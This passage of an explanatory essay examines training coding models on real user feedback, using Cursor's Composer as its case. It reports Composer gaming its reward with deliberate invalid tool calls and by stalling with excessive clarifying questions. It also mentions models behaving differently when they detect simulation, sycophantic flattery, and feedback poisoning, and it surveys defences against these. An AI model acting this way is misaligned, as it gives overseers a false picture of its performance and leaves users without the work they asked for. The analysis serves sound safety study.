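The improvements are small, and the post doesn't give a sample size or margin of error. It is also unclear whether the first two figures are percentage points or relative changes. If they are relative, and 10% of users' messages had expressed dissatisfaction before, the share would have fallen to about 9.7%. By the formula used earlier for the travel company, confirming that drop would take about 142,000 messages per group. Cursor has enough traffic for this, but most of its customers would not.

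Kept edits are better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up, because programmers have to work with the code they keep. But people sometimes keep code they haven't checked, and the share of edits kept can rise even as the model becomes less useful. Suppose a model makes 100 edits and users keep 80. If it stops attempting the 20 riskiest, of which users would have kept 10, the share rises to 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, although users end up with 10 fewer edits they would have kept.

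The cycle also played a limited part in building the model. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the main reinforcement learning for Composer 2 took place in simulated coding sessions. Cursor used real users' reactions to adjust a model that was already capable.

### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Composer calls tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so these examples received no reward or penalty. Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at the task.

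Suppose, for illustration, that success earns 1 point, failure loses 1 and a broken call scores 0. Attempting a task with a 20% chance of success then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, so a broken call is the better choice. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also loses 1 point, attempting the task is better again.

The other problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, so Cursor couldn't penalise them all. But nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too many, and the share of sessions with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the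 rate.

### Do real users make reward hacking easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and object when it cheats, so each attempt becomes "a bug report".

Federico Cassano, a Cursor researcher, gives some support for this in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He says a model can sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks in it that it wouldn't use in production. Training on real sessions removes that difference. Cursor also ran into unexpected reward hacking in the artificial tasks it used for Composer 2.5. In some of these tasks, the model had to rebuild a deleted feature and pass a set of tests.

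But Cursor's two examples fit the argument poorly. Users may well have disliked the broken tool calls, but the training software discarded those cases, so their annoyance could not reduce the reward. Cursor found the excessive questions by watching the editing rate, not from users' complaints. Cursor also monitors simulated training, where it noticed Composer 2 leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and added rewards to correct such habits. Monitoring can therefore expose a hack in either setting.

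Jackson and colleagues make their claim on the condition that the reward truly captures what users want, and that condition fails in reward hacking. Users can expose a fault only if they notice it, dislike it and react in a way that the software records as negative. Programmers often notice when code doesn't run but are less likely to notice a security flaw. In the GPT-4o episode, many users seemed to like the flattery that the reward had encouraged. Real users are a useful extra check for visible failures, but the claim doesn't hold in general.

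Longer tasks may make user feedback more useful. In March 2026, users usually reacted within an hour when Composer suggested an edit. Cursor expected future models to work unattended for several hours before returning a finished result, which would make feedback less frequent but clearer. The drawback is that one verdict would have to cover hundreds of separate decisions.

### Defending against dishonest feedback

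As Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues found in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), malicious users can distort a model that a provider trains on their votes.

Limiting how much any one account can contribute is a basic defence. OpenAI capped the number of prompts from each customer for InstructGPT, and Meta capped each character's share of its sample, though both did so mainly to keep the data varied. A cap fails if one person controls many accounts, so the provider also has to look for accounts that behave alike.

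Another defence is to combine votes in a way that gives people no reason to lie. The Borda count, which ordinary reward models in effect use, can reward dishonesty. In the earlier example, B beat A by 70% to 60% because everyone preferred B to its slightly worse copy, C. If A's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average drops to 40%, C's is 50% and A wins with 60%. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a training method designed to remove the incentive to lie, without paying people for honesty. This addresses people who want the model to reflect their own views, but it may not deter someone who only wants to cause damage.

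A provider can also estimate how far to trust each source. A rater who picks the worse answer 84% of the time is as informative as one who picks the better answer equally often, if the provider reverses the first rater's choices. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a method that learns to trust some raters, ignore others and reverse the choices of those who consistently disagree with the rest. The method needs a reliable majority, because if hostile raters outnumber honest ones, it can reverse the honest raters' choices. It also assumes that everyone shares the same goal, so it could treat a minority with different values as hostile and train the model on the opposite of what they want.

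Other methods try to make training less sensitive to false labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) adapts DPO to withstand a limited number of deliberately reversed comparisons. According to the paper, most earlier work on fixed data sets dealt with random mistakes. The provider still has to guess the number of reversed comparisons to protect against, and people can also write dishonest corrections.

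All of these defences need to be backed by tests that don't depend on users' votes. Before each release, the provider can check the new version on questions with known answers and on tasks whose results software can verify, and keep the previous version ready in case the tests miss a problem. It also needs records of which feedback went into which version, so that it can remove bad data and retrain. At Cursor's pace of several releases a day, automated tests would have to do most of this checking because people couldn't do it all by hand, and such tests catch only the kinds of damage that someone thought to test for.
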